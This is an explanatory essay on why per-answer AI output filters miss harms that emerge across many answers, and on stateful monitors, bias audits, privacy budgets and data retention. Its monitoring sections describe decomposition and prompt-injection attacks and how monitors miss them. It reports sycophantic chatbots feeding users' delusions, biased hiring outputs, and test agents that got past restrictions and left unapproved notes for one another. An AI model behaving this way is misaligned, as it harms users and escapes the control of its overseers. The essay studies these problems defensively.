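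Facts aren't enough for a filter. Grounding checks make many errors even when they are given the policy, because software still has to work out what an answer means. Sensible people could disagree about whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" promises a refund. The shop has to settle what counts as a promise before a filter can be right or wrong about it. After that, the remaining errors are ordinary ones, which better models can reduce.

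### The cost of blocking more

Amer and colleagues argue that a filter can create new dangers if it blocks whenever it is unsure, even though this seems the safest way to handle unavoidable errors. Suppose the kitchen shop worries about lawsuits and blocks every answer suggesting that its products are dangerous. If a customer writes that her kettle smells of burning and the model answers "Unplug it and don't use it again", the filter blocks that warning.

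Amer and colleagues give examples with higher stakes, such as a research tool that withholds an idea needed to find a remedy, or a security tool that excludes an unfamiliar way of spotting a weakness. A strict filter may also suppress an argument that would have shown what was wrong with its own rules. Telling users that a filter exists doesn't solve this, because they can't see what it removed. These are possibilities, and Amer and colleagues don't claim that any particular filter has done such harm. Their theorem implies that a sound guard for an undecidable policy blocks infinitely many permitted texts, but not that any of those texts is valuable.

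Some errors are much worse than others. Blocking a student's harmless chemistry question is a nuisance, while letting through instructions for making a nerve agent could kill people. Ray formalizes this difference by fixing the highest acceptable rate of misses, then choosing the filter that meets it with the fewest false blocks. The second step is needed because a filter that blocks everything satisfies any limit on misses. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies on the meaning or effects of responses state a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it assumes.

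The reply is convincing when a blocked user can easily get help elsewhere, and much weaker when the blocked text is an urgent warning. But a filter can sometimes block an answer and still help the user. Amer and colleagues concede that several different responses may serve the same need, and that a filter might have to pass just one of them to meet it. The shop could replace any blocked answer about a faulty appliance with a prepared message telling the customer to unplug it and ring the shop. A research tool can't do the same for a new idea, because nobody can write the substitute in advance.

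## Answers that are acceptable one by one and harmful together

Even a filter that judged each answer perfectly on its own would let some harm through, because a group of acceptable answers can be harmful together. Amer and colleagues leave such combinations out of their analysis, since in their theorems a policy is a set of individually forbidden responses. The kitchen shop's limit of 200 goodwill vouchers is a different kind of policy because it applies to the total across answers.

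Collective harm is harm from a set of responses, each of which a reviewer would accept on its own. In a cumulative case, each answer does a small harm that a reviewer could see and would accept, but the total is a problem. For example, a shop may accept the cost of one £20 voucher but not the total cost of many. In a compositional case, a reviewer would find no fault in any single answer, however closely they studied it, because the harm comes from how the answers fit together.

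### Two salary totals

Suppose the shop's managers can ask an internal chatbot about budgets. One of them asks what the ten people in the buying team earn in total, and the chatbot answers £520,000. Ann is about to move to another department, so a second manager asks what the other nine earn. The answer is £462,000. Anyone who reads both answers can work out that Ann earns £58,000.

Neither answer reveals a salary on its own. The first is consistent with Ann earning £20,000 or £90,000, and the second leaves her out, so there is no reason for a personal-data filter to mask either figure. A rule against totals for fewer than five people wouldn't block them either, because they cover ten and nine people. Whichever total the managers ask for second lets them work out Ann's salary by subtraction, so the second answer is no more at fault than the first.

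Assistants that remember earlier conversations can combine such pieces themselves. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this with private facts that each consist of a service somebody used, the place and the date. An answer counts as a complete disclosure only if it links all three to the right person. The test also measures whether the assistant still does its job.

### What a filter without memory can enforce

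A stateless filter judges each response without any record of earlier ones. It therefore allows any collection of answers that would each pass individually, whether or not they are safe together.

Let *a* be the total for ten people and *b* the total for nine. The shop wants its managers to be able to get either answer, but not both. A stateless filter has only four options:

| Filter passes | *a* alone | *b* alone | Both |
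|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only *a* | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Only *b* | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Neither | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The shop wants "allowed, allowed, blocked", but no row has that combination. The filter must either block a useful answer or allow the harmful pair. A better classifier can't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on how the filter decides which texts belong in *P*. Random decisions don't solve the problem either. If the filter independently blocks each of the two useful answers 10% of the time, it still releases both answers in 81% of the pairs.

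This resembles the earlier argument about two shops whose chatbots give identical answers. Here the missing fact is whether the other total has already been released. The text of an answer doesn't show that, but a filter that kept a record of earlier answers would have this information.

### Properties of sets of behaviours

Computer scientists met this problem in security work long before chatbots. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes one run of a system as a trace, the sequence of states the system goes through. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. "Never send anything over the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because an inspector can check it one run at a time. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of traces, so it can forbid a combination of runs even if each run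 is acceptable by itself.

Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty. If the trace property permits the runs in *P*, the hyperproperty permits exactly the subsets of *P*, which together form the power set of *P*. A stateless filter likewise permits a set of answers exactly when it permits each answer in the set.

Most rules about combinations don't have this form. Two possible answers make four possible collections, including the empty one, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for which collections to permit. A stateless filter can enforce only four of these, one for each row of the table. With three possible answers, it can enforce 8 rules out of 256. With ten, it can enforce 1,024 out of 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

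One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit on a system's average response time. If the average over all runs must be under a second, whether a run with a three-second delay is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. Every rule against leaking secrets that they investigated was also a hyperproperty and not a trace property, and they believe that leaks by nature depend on how runs relate to each other. The leak of Ann's salary fits that description.

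However, what counts as one run is partly a choice. The voucher limit is a hyperproperty if each conversation is a run, but if the shop treats its whole history as one run, the limit becomes an ordinary trace property, "never send a 201st voucher", which a program can enforce by counting the vouchers sent.

### Small credits and a fixed budget

Suppose a shop sets aside £4,000 a month for goodwill and lets its chatbot offer a £20 voucher to any customer whose goods arrived damaged. In a month with 300 such complaints, the chatbot gives away £6,000, which is £2,000 over budget, although every offer followed the rule.

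A rule on single answers could protect the budget if the shop knew the largest number of complaints it could get. If that number were 1,000, no voucher could be worth more than £4, and a £4 voucher might annoy a customer with a smashed mixer more than no voucher at all. In a quiet month with 150 complaints, the shop would spend £600 and leave £3,400 of its goodwill budget unused.

### The cancer survivor and the insurer

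Collective harm can also develop over months and involve several companies. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, define a compositional privacy harm by three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful by itself.
2. Each step is necessary. Without any one of them, the information would not have reached the place where it did harm.
3. The whole chain takes information out of the setting in which the person shared it. This breaks the norms of that setting, or a law that protects the information, and has a real effect on the person.

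The third condition draws on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. KC and colleagues illustrate the definition with an invented cancer survivor, X, who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the past diagnosis. X has switched on a chatbot's memory feature and talks to it about the fear that the cancer will return. Later, X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot uses its memory to draft answers that never mention cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits them, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk.

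The usual checks cover one company at a time. The chatbot's operator assesses whether its stored memories are secure, and the insurer assesses whether its software treats applicants' answers accurately and without bias. Neither assessment covers how an applicant came to give those answers. If the applicant contests the insurer's decision, the evidence will be the answers the applicant submitted.

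At least one step may have been unlawful. X confided in the chatbot for support, so using the information for an insurance form could break the European rule that companies may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for. KC and colleagues reply that the operator's declared purpose, "personalised assistance", covers both uses. They concede that the insurer may have unknowingly broken the law if the survivor's right extends to indirect signs of the diagnosis.

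The example is therefore less clear-cut than the two salary totals. An output filter would have its best chance of catching the problem in the draft, but a heart patient may have to tell an insurer "I attend regular hospital follow-ups". A filter that receives only the draft can't distinguish the heart patient from X. A filter that also had X's history and the relevant law could have removed the hints, but it would have had to handle X's medical history itself.

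Nobody has shown how often this happens, and KC and colleagues make a legal argument without measuring it. ChatGPT does have a memory feature that extracts health disclosures and combines them into condensed profiles. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines how it does this in an audit of around 180,000 ChatGPT conversation logs from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

### Polite rejections

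Suppose a model that answers job applications sends this rejection: "Thank you for applying. We enjoyed reading about your experience, but we have decided not to take your application further." No filter described so far would stop this letter, and nobody could tell from it whether the model discriminates. But if the model accepts 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the pattern is obvious from the totals.

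US regulators have used a simple test for such totals since 1978. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the highest rate is 60%, the threshold is 48%, so a rate of 30% is well below it.

The ratio doesn't show how certain the result is. If the model had accepted 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from the other, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. With 100 applicants in each group and the same acceptance rates, it would do so less than once in 10,000 times. Even then, the gap may be due to differences in the applicants' qualifications rather than their group.

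The test's legal future is also doubtful, though its arithmetic will still be a useful first check. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines containing the rule conflict with the main federal law on job discrimination, and the government's personnel office then removed references to them from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also wants to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission's proposal went to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date.

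To rule out differences in qualifications, researchers give a model the same application under different names. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five models write more than two million emails telling applicants the outcome, which the models were left to choose. Acceptance rates for the best- and worst-treated of six groups differed by only 1.60 to 3.78 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 accepted 28.23% of applicants with Hispanic women's names and 24.45% of those with Hispanic men's names, a ratio of 0.87, which passes the four-fifths test. But for secretary jobs, it accepted 30% of Hispanic women and 21.5% of White men, a ratio of 0.72, which fails. An employer that checked only the overall figures would have missed the disparity among secretaries.

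Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model had to decide whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. These are the decisions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model:

| Decision | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both applicants | 22,628 | 94.2% |
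| Only the applicant with a White name invited | 953 | 4.0% |
| Only the applicant with a Black name invited | 443 | 1.8% |

The applicant's name usually made no difference to the decision, and in almost a third of the cases where it did, it helped the Black applicant. So even a reviewer who saw both decisions from one pair could not infer which group the model favoured overall. A reviewer can detect the bias towards White names, 2.12 percentage points, only by counting the outcomes across the pairs.

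In this experiment the bias has since disappeared or reversed. Every model released from 2024 onwards either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

But which gender a model favours depends on what it has to write. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. All five gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%, though individual résumés could go either way. Some of the models were old, and the versions also differed in stereotyped descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Still, an employer that counted only its interview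 invitations could conclude that its model favours women while the same model suggests lower pay for them.

Unlike the voucher log, a log of everything the model wrote is not enough for the employer to determine whether a particular rejection was discriminatory. That depends on what the model would have written to the same person under another name, which the log doesn't include. The employer has to compare groups of real applicants or run its own matched tests.

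### Agreement over a long conversation

In early 2025, an accountant called Eugene Torres started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish ideas. Many people blame sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

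Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how this could happen even if the chatbot never said anything false. Their simulated user wonders whether, say, vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. She starts with even odds, and each round of the conversation goes like this:

1. She voices one of the two views, choosing at random in proportion to how much she believes it.
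2. The chatbot finds two true facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports a fact that supports what she has just said, if it has one.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

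Each reported fact changes her odds by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5. One fact is mild evidence and moves her from 50% to 60%. But if she hears twelve more facts for one side than for the other, she becomes more than 99% sure.

An impartial chatbot would report a fact supporting the false view 40% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters can do so 64% of the time when the user has voiced the false view, because that is the chance that at least one of its two facts supports that view. When she has voiced the true view, it reports a fact supporting the false view only 16% of the time. The average round therefore pushes her further towards the false view once she believes it with a probability above about 71%.

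Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot reported only true facts, the share of users who became 99% sure of a false view still rose with sycophancy, and the rise was significant even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. Telling users about sycophancy made this less common but did not prevent it. A grounding check would have passed every reply from this chatbot. However, the simulated users could learn only from the chatbot, while real users can also ask other sources, such as a doctor.

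Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then tested how well earlier messages predicted later ones. The predictions were significantly better when they allowed for the chatbot influencing the person. The effect of a delusion-endorsing chatbot message on the person halved in less than one turn, but effects could build up if another such message arrived before the last had faded. On average, the strongest influence was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Better prediction doesn't prove causation, and most of the data came from people who felt chatbots had harmed them.

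### Single answers that were bad already

The same logs support a sceptical view of collective harm, that the single answers were at fault and were judged too leniently. Mehta and colleagues found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of chatbot messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. One chatbot described a user's idea as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Torres's chatbot advised him to take more ketamine. A filter could flag that advice without access to earlier messages, and such cases are a reason to improve the checks on single answers before building anything more complicated.

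The sceptical view doesn't explain everything, though. People who labelled the messages for Mehta and colleagues agreed only moderately on which ones endorsed a delusion, so a filter would face many borderline cases. It would also have to allow some encouragement, since "That's an interesting idea, tell me more" is a good reply to most users.

A fair way to sort the cases is to show a reviewer one answer and every relevant fact except the other answers. If the reviewer objects, the answer was bad by itself, and a better-informed filter could catch it. The reviewer would immediately reject the advice about ketamine, and would probably reject X's insurance draft after learning the diagnosis and the law. But the reviewer would accept either of the salary totals and any of the vouchers, and could also accept a rejection letter if a fair employer might have turned the applicant down.

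### Stricter rules for single answers

An operator can always prevent harmful combinations by having the filter block at least one answer from each, and sometimes users lose little. If managers rarely need salary totals, the shop can tell its chatbot not to give any and have the accounts department handle the few requests.

But a filter can easily block too little. Suppose it blocks the total for all ten people but allows the total for any nine. There are ten such totals, each leaving out one person. Every salary appears in nine of them, so they add up to nine times £520,000. A reader who has all ten can divide their sum by nine to get the blocked figure, then subtract each total from it to get each person's salary. The shop would have to block nearly all the useful totals to be safe.

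A stricter filter doesn't help with biased hiring, because the employer needs both acceptances and rejections. The employer could delete names before the model reads the applications, but that changes the model's input rather than filtering its output. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, deleting the names would have made the two applications in each pair identical. But when Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions separately from names and pronouns on 300 résumés, male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in every case. A real applicant's way of describing herself would remain after the employer deleted her name.

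### Responsibility for the combination

Another objection is that whoever combines the answers is responsible for the result. A colleague who does the subtraction to discover Ann's salary does deserve much of the blame. But blaming the colleague doesn't make the salary private again, and two managers asking ordinary questions could cause the same leak by accident.

In hiring, each applicant receives one letter, and only the employer or its software supplier has all of them. Courts may hold both the employer and the supplier accountable. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

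Answers can also be combined without any person involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their restrictions and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was wrong by itself, but according to KC and colleagues, agents had also left notes in shared file storage, where agents working on other tasks found them, and nobody had designed or approved this exchange.

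KC and colleagues argue that responsibility should depend on each party's role in moving information out of its setting, and should not fall automatically on whoever operates the interface. In their insurance example, the chatbot's operator could have kept notes from personal conversations out of paperwork, and the insurer could have made its software ignore hints about past illness. X combined the information by submitting the form, but had little chance of knowing what the insurer's software would infer from a hospital follow-up.

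## Checking many answers at once

Engineers call a check stateful if it keeps a record of earlier answers and uses it in its verdicts. Which collective harms it can catch depends on what it remembers:

| Check | What it remembers | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a conversation | The messages so far | A chatbot that keeps endorsing a user's delusion | Harm spread over several conversations |
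| Record per account | Earlier answers to the same customer | A customer who collects voucher after voucher | Several accounts that each get a little |
| Statistics on a sample | Totals for groups of answers | Biased rejections | Rare combinations |
| Budget | How much of a limit is left | Overspending on vouchers, or revealing too much about one person | Harm that nobody has expressed as a number |

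Harm spread over several companies, as with the cancer survivor and the insurer, escapes all four unless the companies share what they know.

### Reviewing a whole conversation

The easiest record to keep is the conversation itself, which the operator can send to the filter with each new answer. But a filter that rereads the whole conversation after every answer reads 5,050 exchanges over a 100-exchange conversation, instead of 100. Software can save some of this repeated work.

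Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes while writing and keeps a running summary of them. With an extra graphics processor and 64 simultaneous users, it slowed the model's output by only 0.6%. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in a test on hacking, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. But it needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its chatbot doesn't have.

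*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 configurations of monitors, which are checks that watch an AI agent as it works, on about 6,200 transcripts. The transcripts covered two threats. In a decomposition attack, a form of compositional harm, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, all within a single conversation. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

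They scored each monitor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). These are four of the monitors, all run on the same language model:

| What the monitor judges | AUC, split requests | AUC, planted instructions | Split requests caught | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without memory | 0.90 | 0.92 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
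| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The last two columns concern split requests only, and allow each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

The monitor without memory did surprisingly well, probably because an agent that carries out a harmful plan eventually has to do something that looks bad. Adding memory still cut the share of missed attacks from about 22% to 6%.

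The monitor that judged the whole conversation's intent did no better than chance on the part of the test with planted instructions. The harmless transcripts there contained the same planted text as the harmful ones, but the agent ignored it. A monitor can tell the two apart by judging the agent's actions, but not by reacting to alarming text.

All the monitors timed their alarms poorly on split requests. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. Even the best monitor did this in only half of the harmful transcripts, and the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold using the test data. Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps. An operator would rather have an early alarm than a late one, but early alarms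 are hard to act on because the steps so far may look just like innocent work.

The monitors also raised false alarms. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step.

Most of the transcripts are synthetic. Gemma 4, a Google model, completed them from the beginnings of earlier test cases and made up the results of the agent's tools. Synthetic data is good for finding blind spots because researchers can build pairs of transcripts that differ in one respect and know roughly where the harm begins. This makes the fall to 0.52 convincing, although the labels are still uncertain. When two language models marked the start of the harm in 40 transcripts, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. Researchers can't use synthetic data to estimate how common such attacks are or how many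 alarms a monitor would raise on real customers, who are mostly harmless and write differently from Gemma. Pramod and colleagues add that a good score doesn't show that a monitor would withstand a determined attacker.

### Records that cover several conversations

The kitchen shop could enforce a rule such as "no more than two vouchers per customer per year" by keeping a table for each account with the date and value of every voucher. This takes little computing and needs no language model. But a record per account would not catch requests for the two salary totals if two managers each asked for one. The shop would have to record which totals it had released about the buying team, whoever asked.

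That works when the operator knows in advance what to protect. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to detect hacking that someone had spread over many accounts, where nobody knows beforehand which conversations belong together. Their monitor works in three steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
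2. The program computes an embedding of the conversation and groups it with similar ones from any account.
3. When a group has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

The third step is slow but rarely needed, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor. In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, compared with 75% for an ordinary monitor with a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8%, compared with 55%, and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The traffic included up to 27,200 harmless conversations, so about 400 would have been interrupted. Real traffic probably contains an even smaller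 share of attacks, in which case most of the alarms would be false.

A drawback of shared memory is that the verdict on one customer's request depends partly on what other people have written. In an early version, ambiguous examples stayed in the memory too long and caused many false alarms, so the researchers had to change how the program stored and ranked them.

### What developers learn from samples

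Chatbot developers regularly analyse large samples of conversations to learn how people use their products. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. A language model notes what each conversation is about, the program groups similar conversations using embeddings, and a model describes each group. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

These analyses have become more frequent. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of June 2026 replaced single-week samples with continuous daily sampling. The daily data showed that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A shop could use daily sampling to notice that its chatbot had started promising more refunds after an update. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, reports what people use ChatGPT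 for, by age group and by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine.

Most of this research describes use rather than harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, estimating how often the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risks more thumbs-up ratings than average, so an operator that waits for complaints would miss many of them.

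Sharma and colleagues point out that such episodes may do little damage individually but add up when they recur. Because privacy rules kept them from following anyone across conversations, their study measures how common these episodes are, but not how often they accumulate in one person's life.

Sampling has a similar weakness with pairs of answers. If a shop reviews a random 1% of its chatbot's answers, it has a 1% chance of seeing any particular answer, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both halves of a harmful pair. Sampling is therefore almost useless for finding a single harmful pair, though it works well for finding tendencies that run through thousands of answers.

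### Bias audits

Discrimination is one such tendency. In a bias audit, the auditor compares the share of favourable decisions that a model makes for each group. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor do this before they use certain automated hiring tools, and again every year. The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them. The employer has to publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark, so a bad result doesn't by itself oblige the employer to stop using the tool.

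A large gap in acceptance rates can be detected with few applicants. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 30% of another, an auditor needs about 40 applicants from each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it accepts 28% and 26%, the auditor needs about 7,700 from each. Few employers have that many applicants for one kind of job, which is a good reason to also test the model with matched applications, such as pairs that differ only in the applicant's name.

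The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group. OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender, so it uses first names and leaves out ambiguous ones. Wrong guesses make any gap look smaller. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the auditor puts 20% of each in the wrong one. True acceptance rates of 60% and 30% would then appear as 54% and 36%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 18.

Even a perfect audit covers only past behavior, so an employer that changes its model a week after the yearly audit may use the new one untested for months.

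### Budgets

The shop can set a budget of 200 vouchers in advance and have a program subtract one before the chatbot offers it. The program has to check how many are left and subtract one in a single step. Otherwise the chatbot could offer the last voucher in two conversations at once. A budget also doesn't account for need, so once the vouchers are gone, a customer with a smashed mixer gets nothing, even if earlier vouchers went to people with scratched spoons.

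Privacy can have a budget too, although it is less obvious what to count. The usual measure is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published answers can reveal about one person. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) gives the standard definition. Take two databases that differ only in one person's data. A program that adds randomness to its answers has a privacy cost of ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results,

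probability with one database ≤ *e*^ε × probability with the other

where *e* is about 2.718. At a cost of 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so the person's data can make any result at most 11% more likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Ann was in the database could become at most 52.5% sure from the answer.

The program usually does this by adding random noise to the true figure. With the most common kind of noise, the average error is the most that one person could change the figure, divided by ε. If the shop publishes how many customers complained about kettles, one customer changes the count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.1 the count is off by 10 on average. That hardly matters if there were 5,000 complaints. But if salaries can be as high as £100,000, the average error in a salary total with the same ε is £1,000,000, so the noise that protects Ann's salary makes the total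 for a team of ten useless.

Privacy losses add up over several answers. If the noise in each answer is independent, the probability of getting a particular series of answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so the limits multiply as well. Ten answers with a privacy loss of 0.1 each have a combined limit of (*e*^0.1)^10 = *e*^1.0, or about 2.72, so their total privacy loss is at most 1.0. The observer who started at 50% could now become up to 73% sure about Ann. This is the basic composition rule. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) states it in a form that also covers cases in which a later answer depends on an earlier one.

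An operator can therefore set a limit on the total cost and stop answering once it is reached. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proposes counting each answer's actual cost, which is often below the worst case. With a limit of 1.0, counting a worst-case cost of 0.1 per answer allows ten answers. If the actual cost averages 0.02, counting that instead allows at least 50 answers on average.

The total privacy loss across all answers matters much more than the loss from one answer. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of chatbots that answer from private documents, warns that a privacy budget for one response does not cover the whole deployment. Some of the systems it covers have a privacy loss of about 5 to 10 per response. At 10 per response, the upper limit on the total loss for a hundred responses is 1,000, which guarantees nothing in practice. Even one response with a loss of 5 could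 change an observer's odds by a factor of 148.

Google has shown that a very small total privacy budget can work for statistics. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations about making and editing images with a total budget of 0.04. They used the method from *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to provide mathematical guarantees, whereas Clio relies on redaction and models' judgement. The researchers could still describe what people did with the images, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of how wordy different kinds of request were. Their guarantee also covers single conversations, not people, so someone with 50 conversations in the sample has a limit of 2.0 instead of 0.04.

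Differential privacy can't protect most of a shop's answers, since a customer needs her real delivery date and not a random one near it. It also doesn't track privacy loss across companies. If two firms each use a privacy budget of 1.0 on data about the same person, the combined limit on privacy loss is 2.0, but neither firm's records would show it.

### The risk of keeping conversations

All these checks need data from earlier conversations, and some need the full text. A shop that stores every conversation to look for harmful patterns also creates a record of addresses, complaints and illnesses that somebody could steal or misuse. Summaries reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Clio removes personal details, drops small groups (for example, those with fewer than 50 conversations) and has a model check each summary for private information, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that private information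 can still leak from its output.

Developers have disagreed publicly about this trade-off. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those from business customers whose data it previously did not store. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Only a small group of approved staff can read stored conversations, normally after an automatic system flags something, and a log records every access.

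Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its data-logging requirement to be unpopular but considered it essential. OpenAI agreed that it had to look for patterns across interactions, but proposed to do so without its staff seeing the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. Automated programs search the conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem.

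Anthropic announced a similar system in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a business can keep the data in its own cloud account, with alarms going to its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some customers may use the latest models without any data storage until the new system is ready. The two companies' approaches are now more alike, and both treat checking each interaction on its own as inadequate for serious misuse. Neither announcement gives error rates. Storing each customer's data separately presumably makes it harder to connect events at two different customers.

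Companies do share some information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over eight months and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Such sharing helps against spies and fraudsters, but it would not have helped the cancer survivor, because neither the chatbot's operator nor the insurer would have noticed anything to report.

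### Late alarms and the decision to act

A pattern appears only after several answers, so the first ones have usually reached people before any alarm. In the busier of Brown and colleagues' simulations, their monitor cut the 99th percentile of detection time from 37 harmful steps to 25, which is still late for the people harmed by those steps. Delay matters less when the operator can undo the harm, as when a shop honours 300 mistaken refund promises or an employer reconsiders rejected applicants. It matters more when the harm is permanent, such as the disclosure of someone's salary.

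Somebody also has to decide what an alarm means. In June 2025, OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province has sued the company.

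In a column on the case for the Korean news site iNews24, the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026) separates what OpenAI admits from what the plaintiffs in this and related lawsuits allege. OpenAI admits that it suspended the account and told nobody. It says the conversations fell short of its internal threshold for contacting police. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's safety team recommended a report and that management overruled the team. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Nobody has established that a report would have prevented the killings.

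Jeong notes that a company that looks for danger may carry more legal responsibility than one that never looked. But reporting too readily can also harm people, since most alarms about rare events are false and a false one could send police to an innocent person's home. He recommends that companies decide in advance who chooses whether to report a threat and how to weigh its specificity, whether it names a target and how soon it might happen. He also recommends that they keep a tamper-proof record of each decision.

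The kitchen shop's decisions are much smaller, but it needs the same arrangement. If its records show on a Saturday night that the chatbot has offered 150 vouchers since lunch, somebody on duty must have permission to turn off the offers.
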